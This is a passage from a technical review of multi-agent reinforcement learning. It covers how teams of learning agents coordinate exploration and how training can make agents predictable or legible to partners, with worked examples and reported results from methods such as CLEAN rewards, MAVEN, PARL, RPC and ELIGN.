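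Colby and colleagues describe the same effect in large teams. If 20 of 100 agents each find a change that would improve the team's reward if the others stayed the same, and all 20 switch at once, the reward may fall. The agents' simultaneous policy changes still affect one another, even though their random draws no longer do.

### Without a known reward function

To calculate C_i exactly, an agent needs to know how G depends on everyone's actions and what those actions were. This is realistic when the task is itself a computation. *Feature Selection as a Multiagent Coordination Problem* (Malialis, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) assigned one agent to each of the thousands of features in a cancer dataset. Each agent decided whether a classifier could use its feature, and the team's reward was the classifier's performance, with a penalty for keeping too many features.

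A program can compute this reward for any combination of features, but it must retrain and retest the classifier each time. With 2,000 features and ε = 0.1, about 100 agents per round would pick an alternative that needs such a test. Among the methods that search by testing subsets on the classifier, only the one with CLEAN rewards learned to stay below the size limit. The best overall results came from a hybrid that discarded most features with a statistical filter and then used learners with the ordinary shared reward. The hybrid may have done best because a smaller team has less exploration noise.

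Most agents don't have a formula for the reward. Colby and colleagues therefore developed an approximate version in which each agent knows only its own action and the reward that the team actually earned. The agent keeps a table Ĝ_i of what the team has earned, on average, when it took each of its own actions. Its approximate reward for an alternative c_i is

$$\hat C_i=\hat G_i(c_i)-\hat G_i(c'_i)$$

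where c′_i is a default action. The table is unreliable at first, because teammates' greedy actions are still changing, and it gets more accurate as they settle down.

However, the agent updates the table only for actions it has taken. It has no real information about an action until that action becomes its greedy one, so it still has to try actions in front of its teammates, though it does this by changing its policy rather than by choosing at random.

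The results varied between tasks. In the sensor task, each agent decides whether to switch on a sensor with a fixed error, and the team tries to make the errors cancel out.

| Task | Agents | Setting | Approximate version's performance, relative to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 1,000 | Lower learning rate | 98% |
| Sensors | 1,000 | Higher learning rate | Better than exact |
| Gaussian squeeze | 1,000 | 10 actions | 75% |
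| Gaussian squeeze | 1,000 | 15 actions | 94% |
| Gaussian squeeze | 2,000 | 15 actions | 96% |

Colby and colleagues report that the approximate version achieves up to 95 per cent of the exact version's performance with 99 per cent less information about the team. They suggest that the approximate version sometimes does better because the agents' tables differ, so fewer agents switch at the same time.

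With 10 actions, difference rewards also beat the approximate version, which reached only 78 per cent of their score, but with 15 actions the approximate version did better. The amount of exploration noise probably explains the reversal. With 10 actions, open exploration adds about 450 to the total, not far above the ideal of 400. With 15 it adds about 700, so the team can't score more than about 150 on average even if every greedy action is 0. The approximation is therefore worth using when exploration lowers the score more than errors in the agents' tables do.

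### Telling learners how much their teammates explore

Agents that have to explore openly can still tell one another how much they are exploring. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used this idea to fix a problem with experience replay. Deep Q-learning usually stores past steps and learns from random samples of them. When several agents learn at once, old samples show teammates following policies they no longer use, which often explored much more.

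Their solution adds a fingerprint of two numbers to each agent's observation O(s), the exploration rate ε and the training iteration e:

$$O'(s)=\{O(s),\varepsilon,e\}$$

The doorway example shows why this helps. Suppose robot A's greedy action is to wait. Its ε falls steadily from 1 to 0.02 over 1,500 crossings and stays there for another 1,000, as in the experiments. Robot A goes with probability ε/2, so going is worth 1 − 3ε to robot B and waiting is worth ε/2.

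Over all 2,500 crossings, ε averages 0.31. If B learns from samples spread evenly over this period without ε as an input, it will estimate that going is worth about 0.06 and waiting 0.16. B will then wait, and the pair will earn almost nothing. If B receives ε as an input, it can learn how the two values depend on ε. At ε = 0.02, going is worth 0.94 and waiting 0.01, so B goes.

Foerster and colleagues tested the method in small StarCraft battles, with three or five marines on each side and one agent controlling each friendly marine. The fingerprint greatly improved results for feed-forward networks, which see only the current observation. They also tried a correction that weights each old sample by how likely the teammates would be to act the same way now. This helped less, because most samples got very low weights.

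Recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations, gained less from the fingerprint, and with three marines they gained nothing. They could already infer from the units' erratic movements that a sample came from early in training. A simple linear model fitted to a recurrent network's internal state predicted ε reasonably well even when the network received no fingerprint. An observer with a memory can therefore often estimate how much an agent explores by watching it.

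The fingerprint makes B's estimates more accurate but leaves all the noise in A's behaviour, so B still can't predict A's individual exploratory moves.

### Holding policies fixed

Agents can also agree to change their policies only at certain times. In Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, each agent keeps one policy through a long exploration phase, in the following way:

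1. At the start of a phase, the agent has a deterministic baseline policy. At each step it follows this policy with probability 1 − ρ, and otherwise picks uniformly at random among all its actions.
2. It runs ordinary Q-learning throughout the phase, but doesn't yet act on what it learns.
3. At the end, it lists every policy whose actions all have estimated values within a small tolerance δ of the best.
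4. If its baseline is on the list, it keeps it. If not, it still keeps it with probability λ, the inertia, and otherwise switches to a random policy from the list.
5. It resets its estimates and starts the next phase.

The agents still sometimes act at random, but no agent's baseline changes during a phase. Each agent therefore faces an ordinary single-agent problem with a fixed amount of noise, which Q-learning can solve if the phase is long enough.

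Inertia keeps agents from always switching at the same time. If both robots at the doorway are waiting and both find that going is better, then with λ = 0.5 there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them switches. If both or neither switch, they have the same chance after the next phase, so they take two phases on average to get through the door without a collision.

Arslan and Yüksel prove that the method works in any weakly acyclic game. In such a game, some series of switches to best replies, made by one agent at a time, leads from any deterministic policies to a deterministic equilibrium. All games in which the agents share one reward are weakly acyclic. The proof also requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, and that ρ and δ are small enough.

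Under these conditions, designers can make the probability of being at an equilibrium as close to 1 as they like by making every phase long enough and waiting for enough phases. If the phases also keep getting longer at a suitable rate, the policies almost surely settle permanently on one equilibrium. Each agent needs to see only the state, its own actions and its own rewards, and doesn't need to know that other agents exist.

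The simulation used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a signal, wrong 30 per cent of the time, indicated whether both players had just cooperated. Each player had four possible policies, making 16 pairs, two of which were equilibria. In one, both players always defect. In the other, both cooperate when the signal indicates that they both cooperated last time. The learners ran for 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 starting pairs, with ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5.

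| Steps per phase | Share of updates at an equilibrium | Agreement with an ideal process |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 25 | 53% | 34% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

The last column shows how often the learners had the same policies as agents that knew their exact best replies. Phases of 100 steps were nearly always enough to find an equilibrium, but not always the one that perfectly informed agents would have found. The first column of results also counts permanent defection as a success.

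Phases also help an observer distinguish exploration from a changed policy. An observer who knows the schedule can treat every deviation within a phase as noise and look for a new policy only when the next phase begins. But the agent responds slowly. If each phase lasts 1,000 steps, an agent that discovers a serious mistake at step 10 will repeat it for the remaining 990 steps.

In the climbing game, both 7 and 11 satisfy the guarantee. If the estimates at the end of each phase are accurate and the starting point is random, the pair again ends at 7 two thirds of the time. The guarantee also requires a low ρ, because at the simulation's value of 0.1 the pair would stay at 6, as ordinary learners do.

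Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2019) uses the same kind of phases in algorithms that aim for the best joint policy rather than just any equilibrium. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (2023) analyses agents whose phases are of limited length and start and end at different times. That is closer to how separately built agents would behave, but a teammate may then change its policy during another agent's phase.

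### One random plan for the whole team

To get from 7 to 11 in the climbing game, both agents have to try action a in the same round. If they explore independently at ε = 0.1, this happens about once in 900 rounds. It is 56 times as common for one agent to try a while the other plays b, and they receive −30 each time.

Now suppose the two agents share a random number generator. In one round out of ten, they use it to pick one of the nine joint actions, and each carries out its part. They therefore try (a, a) once in 90 rounds on average. Because the plan is shared, they can record 11 as its value instead of averaging it with the failed attempts at a. Since the payoffs are fixed, one trial is enough to show that this plan is the best.

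A shared draw also solves the problem of two identical robots at a doorway. Acting independently, they could earn no more than 0.14 per attempt. If both see the same coin toss, and heads means the robot on the north side goes, they earn 1 every time.

But the number of joint plans grows quickly. Ten agents with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions in one round, and far more joint plans over a whole episode. In *MAVEN*, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) have the agents learn a small set of plans. At the start of each episode, a network draws a value z, which every agent receives. In one set of experiments, z had 16 possible values. Each agent then acts greedily until the episode ends, using action values that depend on z and its own observations, so the only deliberate randomness is in the choice of z.

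The network that draws z is trained to favour values that lead to high rewards. Another network predicts z from the team's behaviour, and training rewards behaviour that makes the prediction more accurate. Without this reward, all 16 values could end up producing the same behaviour. In tests on a StarCraft map, the team did worse when the researchers drew z uniformly, and worse again when they also removed the reward for distinct behaviour.

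Mahajan and colleagues designed MAVEN to overcome a weakness in QMIX, the value decomposition method that underestimated the best outcome in an earlier example. In their example game, two agents each choose A, B or C. The reward is 10.4 if both choose A, 0 if one chooses A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. After trying all combinations equally often, QMIX estimated the reward at 6.08 for both choosing A and 11.87 for both choosing C. According to their formula, QMIX would still choose wrongly if the reward for both choosing A were as high as 15.

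Their analysis also shows that in such games, a higher epsilon-greedy exploration rate makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action in a fixed amount of training. More exploration produces more failed combinations, and QMIX can't represent the value of the successful one separately.

In a ten-step game built to test this, QMIX settled on a policy worth 10, while MAVEN found the best one, worth 13 (medians over 20 runs). On StarCraft maps, where each agent controls one unit, MAVEN did much better than the alternatives on the two hardest maps reported and about as well as QMIX on easier ones. In another test, two marines could reach an enemy through a short or a long corridor, and the researchers closed the short one halfway through training. MAVEN soon switched to the long corridor, but QMIX never recovered.

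Mahajan and colleagues don't report a test on the climbing game. MAVEN learns what each value of z means, so no value is guaranteed to lead both agents to choose a. A shared plan lets both agents change their actions at the same time, but the team still has to find the right plan.

The plan adds no uncertainty for a teammate that knows z. With 16 plans, it adds at most 4 bits per episode for an observer who knows the agents' policies but not z. By comparison, two agents that explore independently at ε = 0.1, with five actions each, add about 112 bits over 100 steps. The observer's uncertainty about z shrinks during the episode because training rewards the team for behaviour that reveals it.

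Recent work still looks for ways to coordinate exploration. The optimistic exploration of Zhang, Wang and colleagues makes good combinations more frequent without a shared plan. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, instead pay each agent a bonus for its own contribution to what the team explores. They start from the difference

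$$\hat r_i=\log p(o_i\mid o_{-i})-\log p(\tilde o_i\mid o_{-i})$$

Here o_i is what agent i observes, o_{−i} is what its teammates observe, and õ_i is agent i's previous observation, used to represent what it would have seen had it done nothing. The difference is positive when the new observation fits what the teammates observe better than the previous one did. The bonus is meant for tasks that give no reward until several agents act together. Aydeniz and colleagues report faster learning there, especially when they combine it with a bonus for individual novelty.

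It is less clear what the bonus encourages, because Aydeniz and colleagues say that it favours observations consistent with the team's behaviour, but their algorithm as written gives a larger bonus for unusual ones. The algorithm estimates each probability by counting similar observations in memory, and it reverses the sign of the difference before turning it into a positive reward. If the new observation has three similar ones in memory and the previous observation has nine, the bonus is about 1.3, while with the counts swapped it is about 0.3. Whichever observations it favours, the bonus changes where a team explores but gives teammates no information about what an agent will do next.

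### What each method requires

These methods suit different situations, because they need different information and different kinds of cooperation.

| Method | What the agent needs to know | What its teammates need to do | Exploration noise they still face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact CLEAN rewards | The reward function and everyone's actions | Act greedily | None |
| Approximate CLEAN rewards | The reward the team earned | Act greedily | None, apart from policy changes |
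| Fingerprints | Teammates' exploration rate and stage of training | Report both | All of it |
| Exploration phases | The state and its own reward | Keep their policies fixed during each phase | A small, constant amount |
| Shared plan | The plan for the episode | Train together and follow the same plan | None if they know the plan |

A robot that learns alongside a person can use few of these methods in full. The person won't follow a random plan and can't report an exploration rate. The robot could explore privately, but only if it can predict how the person would have reacted to each alternative. It can more easily keep its own policy fixed for a day at a time, which gives the person a chance to learn its habits. However, the convergence guarantee no longer applies, because the person may change their behaviour at any moment.

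Designers could also have a team follow shared plans in a simulator until it found (a, a), then switch to private exploration once it was deployed. Each agent would then calculate a loss of 41 from switching to b and 11 from switching to c, so both would stay on a. This would preserve the best outcome, which private exploration can't discover from (b, b).

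## Rewarding predictable behaviour during training

Designers can penalise unpredictability in the objective so that an agent prefers a policy that is easy to forecast over an erratic one that would otherwise earn the same reward. Private exploration, fixed phases and shared plans change how the agent searches for a good policy, but they do not create this preference.

The most direct version is Predictability-Aware RL, or PARL, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues first posted in November 2023 and published in revised form in June 2025. The agent maximises

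$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]-k\,h$$

where h is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty per step about the next state, and k is the price of each unit of it.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a yard over ice or over dry ground. On ice it earns 1.0 per step, but it moves in the intended direction only 65 per cent of the time, and it slips left 17.5 per cent of the time and right 17.5 per cent. The dry route is longer and earns 0.9 per step, but the robot never slips. A step on ice has 1.28 bits of entropy and a step on dry ground has none. Measured by the average per step, the dry route is better once k, the penalty per bit of entropy, is above 0.1/1.28, or about 0.08.

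### Taking the policy out of the penalty

The entropy rate is awkward to use as a penalty. An ordinary reward depends on the state and the action, so the agent can collect it one step at a time. Uncertainty about the next state also depends on the policy's probabilities for the other actions, so it changes when the policy does.

PARL therefore uses a surrogate. If P(x,u,y) is the probability that action u in state x leads to state y, the surrogate is

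$$s(x,u)=-\sum_y P(x,u,y)\log P(x,u,y)$$

This is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows which action the agent has chosen. Its long-run average under a policy π is the surrogate rate, h_s(π). Knowing the action can't increase uncertainty on average, so the surrogate rate is never higher than the true entropy rate, h(π). The two rates are equal for a deterministic policy.

This is enough to show that some deterministic policy has the lowest possible entropy rate. Because s depends only on the state and the action, minimising its average is a standard problem, and with finitely many states and actions it always has a deterministic solution π\*. (The proof assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other.) For any other policy π,

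$$h(\pi)\;\ge\;h_s(\pi)\;\ge\;h_s(\pi^*)\;=\;h(\pi^*)$$

so no policy, random or not, has a lower true entropy rate than π\*. The result covers the global minimum of the penalty alone. Training usually finds only a local optimum, and a random policy that is locally best for the surrogate may not be locally best for the true entropy rate.

### The training loop

The main version of PARL adds the penalty to PPO. After some initial training of the model on random behaviour, each round goes as follows:

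1. The agent follows its current policy for a fixed number of steps and stores what happened.
2. It trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action.
3. It uses the model's errors to estimate s for each step, and averages these to estimate the surrogate rate.
4. It works out which change to the policy would raise the reward and which would lower the surrogate rate, and makes a weighted combination of the two, with k as the weight on the second.
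5. It updates its value functions for reward and for entropy.

The entropy value function W(x) estimates how much more uncertainty than average lies ahead from state x. In step 4, the agent judges a move from x to y by

$$s(x,u)-h_s+W(y)-W(x)$$

The robot is therefore penalised for stepping from dry ground to the edge of the ice, even if the step itself is safe, because W is higher at the edge.

The model predicts only the average next state and treats its errors as a bell curve, so the estimated entropy is essentially the logarithm of the squared prediction error. This is much simpler than learning full transition probabilities, but the penalty is only as good as the model. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives a bound. If the model never misjudges the probability of any event by more than δ, then with |X| states its estimate of s is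 wrong by at most

$$\delta\log(|X|-1)-\delta\log\delta-(1-\delta)\log(1-\delta)$$

The robot at the five-corridor junction has 16 states and an entropy rate of 0.14 bits per step. An error of one percentage point in its model could shift the estimate of that rate by up to 0.12 bits, almost as much as the entropy rate that training is meant to reduce.

### Results in traffic

Jarne Ornia and colleagues tested PARL in a driving simulator that rewards a car for keeping to a desired speed and penalises collisions.

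| Scenario | Method | Reward per episode | Steps per episode | Speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| Highway | PARL, k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| Highway | PARL, k = 0.5 | 21.03 | 29.60 | 5.06 | −1.51 |
| Highway | PARL, k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 29.26 | 32.92 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| Roundabout | PARL, k = 0.1 | 28.86 | 32.98 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
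| Roundabout | PARL, k = 0.5 | 17.99 | 23.45 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| Roundabout | PARL, k = 1 | 16.83 | 22.05 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

The entropy rates are negative because positions and speeds are continuous, and for continuous quantities only differences in entropy have a clear meaning. If the figures are natural logarithms of squared errors, the drop from −0.88 to −1.51 on the highway means the model's squared error fell by almost half.

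On the highway, the PARL car slowed down and stopped overtaking. At k = 1 it earned less reward per step than the PPO car (0.71 compared with 0.77), but its episodes lasted 21 per cent longer, so it earned more per episode. Most of the benefit was already there at k = 0.1.

In the roundabout, by contrast, none of the three values of k gave both a high reward and a clearly lower entropy rate. At k = 0.1, reward stayed high but the entropy rate hardly changed. At k = 1, the entropy rate fell sharply, but reward fell by 42 per cent, episodes were a third shorter and the car drove 35 per cent faster. Jarne Ornia and colleagues explain that the roundabout is the main source of uncertainty, so the agent gets through it as fast as possible. The shorter episodes and lower rewards suggest more collisions, although the results don't include a collision rate.

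A car that rushes through a roundabout reduces the uncertainty it faces, but other drivers may well find the car harder to deal with.

### Whose uncertainty falls

At the junction, each of the five actions leads to one particular corridor, so s is zero for all of them and PARL's penalty is zero whatever the robot does. A robot that picks corridors uniformly at random minimises the surrogate just as well as one that always takes the same corridor, even though an observer faces 0.56 bits of uncertainty at ε = 0.1 and the full 2.32 bits at ε = 1. The proof shows only that a deterministic policy is among the minimisers, and the penalty gives the agent no incentive to choose it over the others.

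Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that the surrogate leaves out the policy's own randomness, and they regard this as useful because the surrogate then doesn't directly discourage exploration. But the penalty therefore steers agents towards predictable surroundings and leaves exploration noise in place.

PARL does well in two small grid tasks. In one, moving obstacles stand between the agent and its goal, and the agent can stop them with a switch that slightly reduces its reward. In the other, part of the floor is slippery and makes the agent spin with probability 0.35. PARL agents consistently switched off the obstacles and avoided the slippery floor, while PPO agents did neither. Both choices would help an observer, since the agent no longer has to dodge obstacles or recover from slips.

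The experiments didn't measure how well any outside observer could forecast the agents. The reported entropy rate comes from the agent's own model, which receives the action as an input. A teammate at the junction doesn't know the action before the robot moves. The model also predicts the agent's next observation, which can include other moving things. In the obstacle task, the observation includes the obstacles' positions, so stopping the obstacles lowers the measured entropy even if the agent's own movements stay the same.

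The measure is harder to interpret in tests on simulated walking machines, because the simulator is deterministic and the true surrogate is therefore zero for every policy. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics* explains that PARL still has an effect because the learned model makes errors, and the penalty moves agents towards simpler movements that the model can learn. For a two-legged walker, k = 0.5 lowered the reported entropy rate from 1.19 to −1.90 but also cut the reward from 2,466 to 1,073. For a four-legged machine, the reward halved even though episodes lasted 988 of a possible 1,000 steps, which suggests that it stayed upright but hardly went anywhere.

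When the PPO walker acted deterministically, its reported entropy rate was still 0.74. The true rate is zero in that case, so the figure must reflect how hard the movement is for this network to learn. That difficulty could still matter to a partner, who also has to learn the agent's habits, though movements that are easy for a neural network to learn may not be easy for a person.

A direct test of how well outsiders can predict an agent would be to train a separate forecaster on only what they can see, without the agent's actions, and compare its errors for PARL and PPO agents.

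### Limiting the information a policy uses

Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, present RPC, a method that maximises reward while limiting the policy to an average of at most C bits of information from its surroundings per episode. In their example of a crowded road, a driver who tailgates and overtakes has to watch the other cars closely and react fast, while one limited to a few bits stays in line and keeps a longer distance.

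An encoder φ turns the state s into a compact representation z, from which the agent chooses its action. A second network, m, predicts the next representation from the current one and the action. The agent's reward at each step becomes

$$r+\lambda\big(\log m(z'\mid z,a)-\log\phi(z'\mid s')\big)$$

where λ is the price per bit, which the algorithm adjusts to keep the agent within its limit. The agent pays for what it reads from the new state but gets a refund for whatever it had already predicted. Suppose z is one of eight positions on the road and the encoder reports the position exactly. If m gave that position a probability of 1/8, the agent pays for 3 bits. If m gave it 0.9, the agent pays for only 0.15 bits. It can therefore save bits by predicting better or by driving where little unexpected happens.

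Because the model and the policy learn together, a highly compressed policy can also act for a while on its own predictions, without new observations. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that their objective is a lower bound on how well the agent would perform this way. They also report that, with the same number of bits, their method earns up to five times the reward of a standard information bottleneck, which compresses each observation separately.

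Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared RPC with a version of PARL based on Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm with a built-in entropy bonus. They also included DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy.

| Task | Method | Reward | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PARL, k = 0.5 | 5,236 | −0.27 |
| Ant | RPC, 5 bits | 5,640 | 1.92 |
| Ant | DDPG | 1,371 | 4.14 |
| Half-cheetah | PARL, k = 0.5 | 11,014 | 0.07 |
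| Half-cheetah | RPC, 5 bits | 6,003 | 2.55 |
| Half-cheetah | DDPG | 10,830 | 3.84 |
| Hopper | PARL, k = 0.5 | 2,645 | −3.69 |
| Hopper | RPC, 5 bits | 2,457 | 1.19 |
| Hopper | DDPG | 1,080 | 0.89 |

They describe the comparison as qualitative because PARL optimises the entropy rate and RPC doesn't. DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy, had the highest entropy rate in two of the three tasks, so a policy without randomness can still produce movements that are hard for a model to forecast.

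RPC shares PARL's main gap. Its limit on bits reduces how much an observer has to know about the agent's surroundings, but it doesn't make the agent's choices certain. A driver who chose every turn by tossing a coin would satisfy any such limit, because they would use no information about the road. The term −log φ even rewards randomness in the encoder, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the encoder itself does entropy-maximising reinforcement learning.

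### Matching what neighbours expect

Both methods so far use only the agent's own view. *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead starts from what the agent's neighbours expect. In one of its tasks, a group of agents has to occupy as many goals as there are agents, and each agent sees only part of the area. If an agent moves towards the nearest goal, as its neighbours would expect, they can leave that goal to it and look for another.

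Ideally, agent i would earn a bonus for matching what each neighbour j predicts:

$$r_{\text{in}}=-\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\big\|o'_i-f_j(o_i,a_i)\big\|$$

N(i) is the set of agents within view, including i itself. o′ᵢ is what i observes next, and f_j is neighbour j's model of how observations change. The bonus reaches its maximum, zero, when all the predictions are exactly right. Agents that train separately can't access one another's models, so i uses its own model in place of f_j and applies it to the part of the scene that both i and j can see.

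The formula doesn't quite match the motivation, because the model receives i's action as an input. Suppose the neighbours expect i to go up towards a goal, and i goes down instead. The model is given the action "down" and predicts the lower position correctly, so i earns the same bonus as if it had gone up. As with PARL, the bonus favours actions with predictable results rather than predictable choices of action.

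A second difficulty is that using the agent's own model works best when the neighbours have learned much the same things, so it helps little with a partner that has different expectations. Ma and colleagues report that the substitution works well in practice and that the method scales to larger groups, except in a task where the agents have different capabilities.

The gains on cooperative tasks were modest. With three agents and three goals, one version of ELIGN averaged 155.9, compared with 139.1 for agents that received only the task reward. With four agents of different abilities, the averages were 292.3 and 284.4. The first gap is only slightly larger than its standard error and the second is smaller than its standard error, so chance could explain either.

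### Staying close to a policy the partner knows

Designers can also start from what the partner already knows. If the partner is familiar with some reference policy, such as an earlier version of the agent or common human habits, the agent can earn reward while staying close to it. Developers of language models often use a penalty of this kind to keep a model near its earlier version during reinforcement learning. It subtracts β times the divergence

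$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are the same. For a single decision, the best policy is then

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big)$$

so the agent departs from the reference only as far as the reward justifies.

This makes the agent's behaviour familiar but not necessarily predictable. A partner who forecasts with the reference policy faces an average surprise of

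$$-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)=H(\pi)+D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty lowers the second term but not the first, which is the agent's own randomness. A designer who cares about how well the partner can predict the agent could instead penalize the agent for the partner's total surprise.

Suppose people in a corridor expect robots to keep right, and the reference policy does so 90 per cent of the time. A robot in training would earn 1 point more by passing on the left than by keeping right. The table shows how often it keeps right under each penalty, calculated using natural logarithms.

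| β | Penalty on divergence | Penalty on surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 14% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 100% |
| 1 | 77% | 100% |
| 2 | 85% | 100% |

The penalty on divergence never makes the robot choose the expected side more than 90 per cent of the time, however large β is, because the robot also copies the reference policy's randomness. The penalty on surprise makes the robot settle on one side, but at a low β it settles on the side that people don't expect. A partner who kept using the reference policy to predict the robot would then be wrong nearly every time, though they could learn the new habit quickly.

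Either penalty also has drawbacks when the reference policy is poor. A robot that stays close to human habits will repeat inefficient ones, and two partners with different references will each find the same robot strange. The reference also gives little guidance in situations that the people who set it never encountered, so the penalty may keep the agent close to an arbitrary choice.

### The conflict with entropy bonuses

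An entropy bonus is a special case of the same formula. For an agent with |A| actions,

$$H(\pi)=\log|A|-D(\pi\,\|\,\text{uniform})$$

so paying an agent for entropy is the same as keeping it close to a reference policy that acts completely at random. That is the least predictable reference there is.

If every action leads to a different known state, uncertainty about the next state is exactly the entropy of the policy. An agent with an entropy bonus of α and a penalty of k on the true entropy rate would then maximise, per decision,

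$$\mathbb{E}[r]+(\alpha-k)\,H(\pi)$$

At k = α the two terms cancel, and when k is larger than α the net effect is a penalty on randomness. In the earlier choice between rewards of 4 and 6 with α = 1, the agent picked the 6 only 88 per cent of the time. Penalising the true entropy rate with k = 1 would make it always pick the 6. Penalising PARL's surrogate instead would leave the figure at 88 per cent for any k, because the surrogate is zero for both actions.

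The Soft Actor-Critic version of PARL keeps the bonus for random actions alongside the penalty for random surroundings. The two are consistent if the designer wants exploration during training and switches to greedy actions at deployment. The switch then removes randomness from the agent's choice of actions, while the penalty encourages the agent to avoid random surroundings.

Penalising the policy's randomness from the start could stop the agent from finding a good policy. Jarne Ornia and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that keeps its entropy rate low by staying in a small set of states. They expect the model's early errors to prevent this by making the penalty too noisy at first to keep the agent there. Their code can also delay the penalty until the agent has learned for a while.

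Training can reduce randomness even without a penalty. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* finds that many policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, lower the policy's entropy as a side effect when training language models to reason, which leaves the model less and less able to explore. It argues that developers should monitor and control entropy throughout training. A penalty on action entropy would speed up this loss. It could also make agents harder for unfamiliar partners to work with, since Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi agents needed a large entropy bonus to become compatible with partners from other training runs.

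### When predictability is a loss

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which an agent should avoid being predictable. Two players each show heads or tails. A wins 1 point from B if the coins match, and B wins 1 point from A if they differ. If A shows heads with probability p and B knows p, B does best to show the opposite of A's more likely side, and A's average result is

$$-\,|2p-1|$$

A breaks even only at p = 1/2.

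| Chance that A shows heads | Entropy | A's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0 |
| 60% | 0.97 bits | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0 bits | 1 |

When A plays one side 60 per cent of the time, its play has almost as much entropy as a fair coin, but A loses 0.2 points per round. Ordinary exploration noise offers little protection, because an epsilon-greedy player with ε = 0.1 plays its greedy side 95 per cent of the time and loses 0.9 points per round.

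Showing each side half the time isn't enough either. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails has an entropy rate of zero, and an opponent who notices the pattern can then win every round.

A penalty of k per bit on the true entropy rate changes A's total to −|2p − 1| − kH(p). This total is highest either at p = 1/2, where it is −k, or at p = 0 and p = 1, where it is −1. If k is above 1, A therefore maximizes its total by always making the same choice, even though it loses every round. PARL's surrogate wouldn't cause this, because it doesn't penalize A for the randomness of its own choice.

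The surrogate can't help a designer who wants more unpredictability, though. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that a policy that maximises the surrogate rate doesn't necessarily maximise the true entropy rate. If a patrol robot can reach any of five doors without error, the surrogate is zero whether the robot visits them in a fixed order or at random. Researchers working on robot patrols and surveillance therefore maximise the entropy rate itself. In the work that Jarne Ornia and colleagues cite, this requires a complete model of the environment.

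ELIGN handles opponents by reversing the sign of its bonus, so agents receive a larger reward when their next observation differs from what the model predicts for nearby adversaries. This version did best in three of the four competitive tasks. In the fourth, which involved deceiving an opponent, the version that rewards matching teammates' expectations did better.

An agent with both teammates and opponents needs to be predictable only to its teammates. Suppose an intruder tries one of five doors while two guards each check one. If the guards follow a fixed rota that the intruder knows, they never catch the intruder. If each guard picks a door at random, they sometimes pick the same one, and they catch the intruder 36 per cent of the time. If they use a random seed that only they share to pick two different doors, they catch the intruder 40 per cent of the time, and each guard always knows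 where the other is.

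## Acting so that observers can infer the goal

Two guards who share a random seed always know where the other will be, but a partner without a shared seed may not know the agent's goal and has to infer it from the agent's movements. The agent can make this easier by choosing its actions partly for what they reveal about its goal. Penalizing the entropy rate is not enough, because the most predictable route may be the same for several goals.

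### The observer's inference

Suppose an observer has a list of possible goals and gives each goal g a probability P(g) at the start. It then watches the agent take actions a₀, a₁ and so on in states s₀, s₁ and so on. By Bayes' rule, its belief becomes

$$P(g\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{k=0}^{t}\pi_g(a_k\mid s_k)$$

Here π_g is the policy the observer expects from an agent with goal g. An action helps the observer infer the goal only if agents with different goals would take it with different probabilities.

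A common choice for π_g is a softmax over the best action values for that goal. The observer then expects mostly efficient behaviour with occasional mistakes. If it expected perfect efficiency, a detour would have probability zero under every goal, and the observer couldn't conclude anything from it. (The earlier rule for the reaching robot hand applies the same idea to whole paths instead of single actions.)

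### A reward for revealing the goal

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, use a framework they introduced in 2024, the policy-legible Markov decision process, or PoLMDP. A Markov decision process is the single-agent version of a stochastic game. The PoLMDP has several possible goals, each with its own reward function and therefore its own best action values Q\*. In place of the task reward, the agent receives the probability that an observer would give to its true goal n after seeing only the current state and action. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula for this legible reward. If all goals are equally likely at the start, it is

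$$r_{\text{leg}}(s,a)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q^*_n(s,a))}{\sum_m \exp(\beta Q^*_m(s,a))}$$

where β sets how strongly the observer expects efficient behaviour. Because this reward ignores the history, an ordinary algorithm can maximise it once the agent knows the best action values for every goal.

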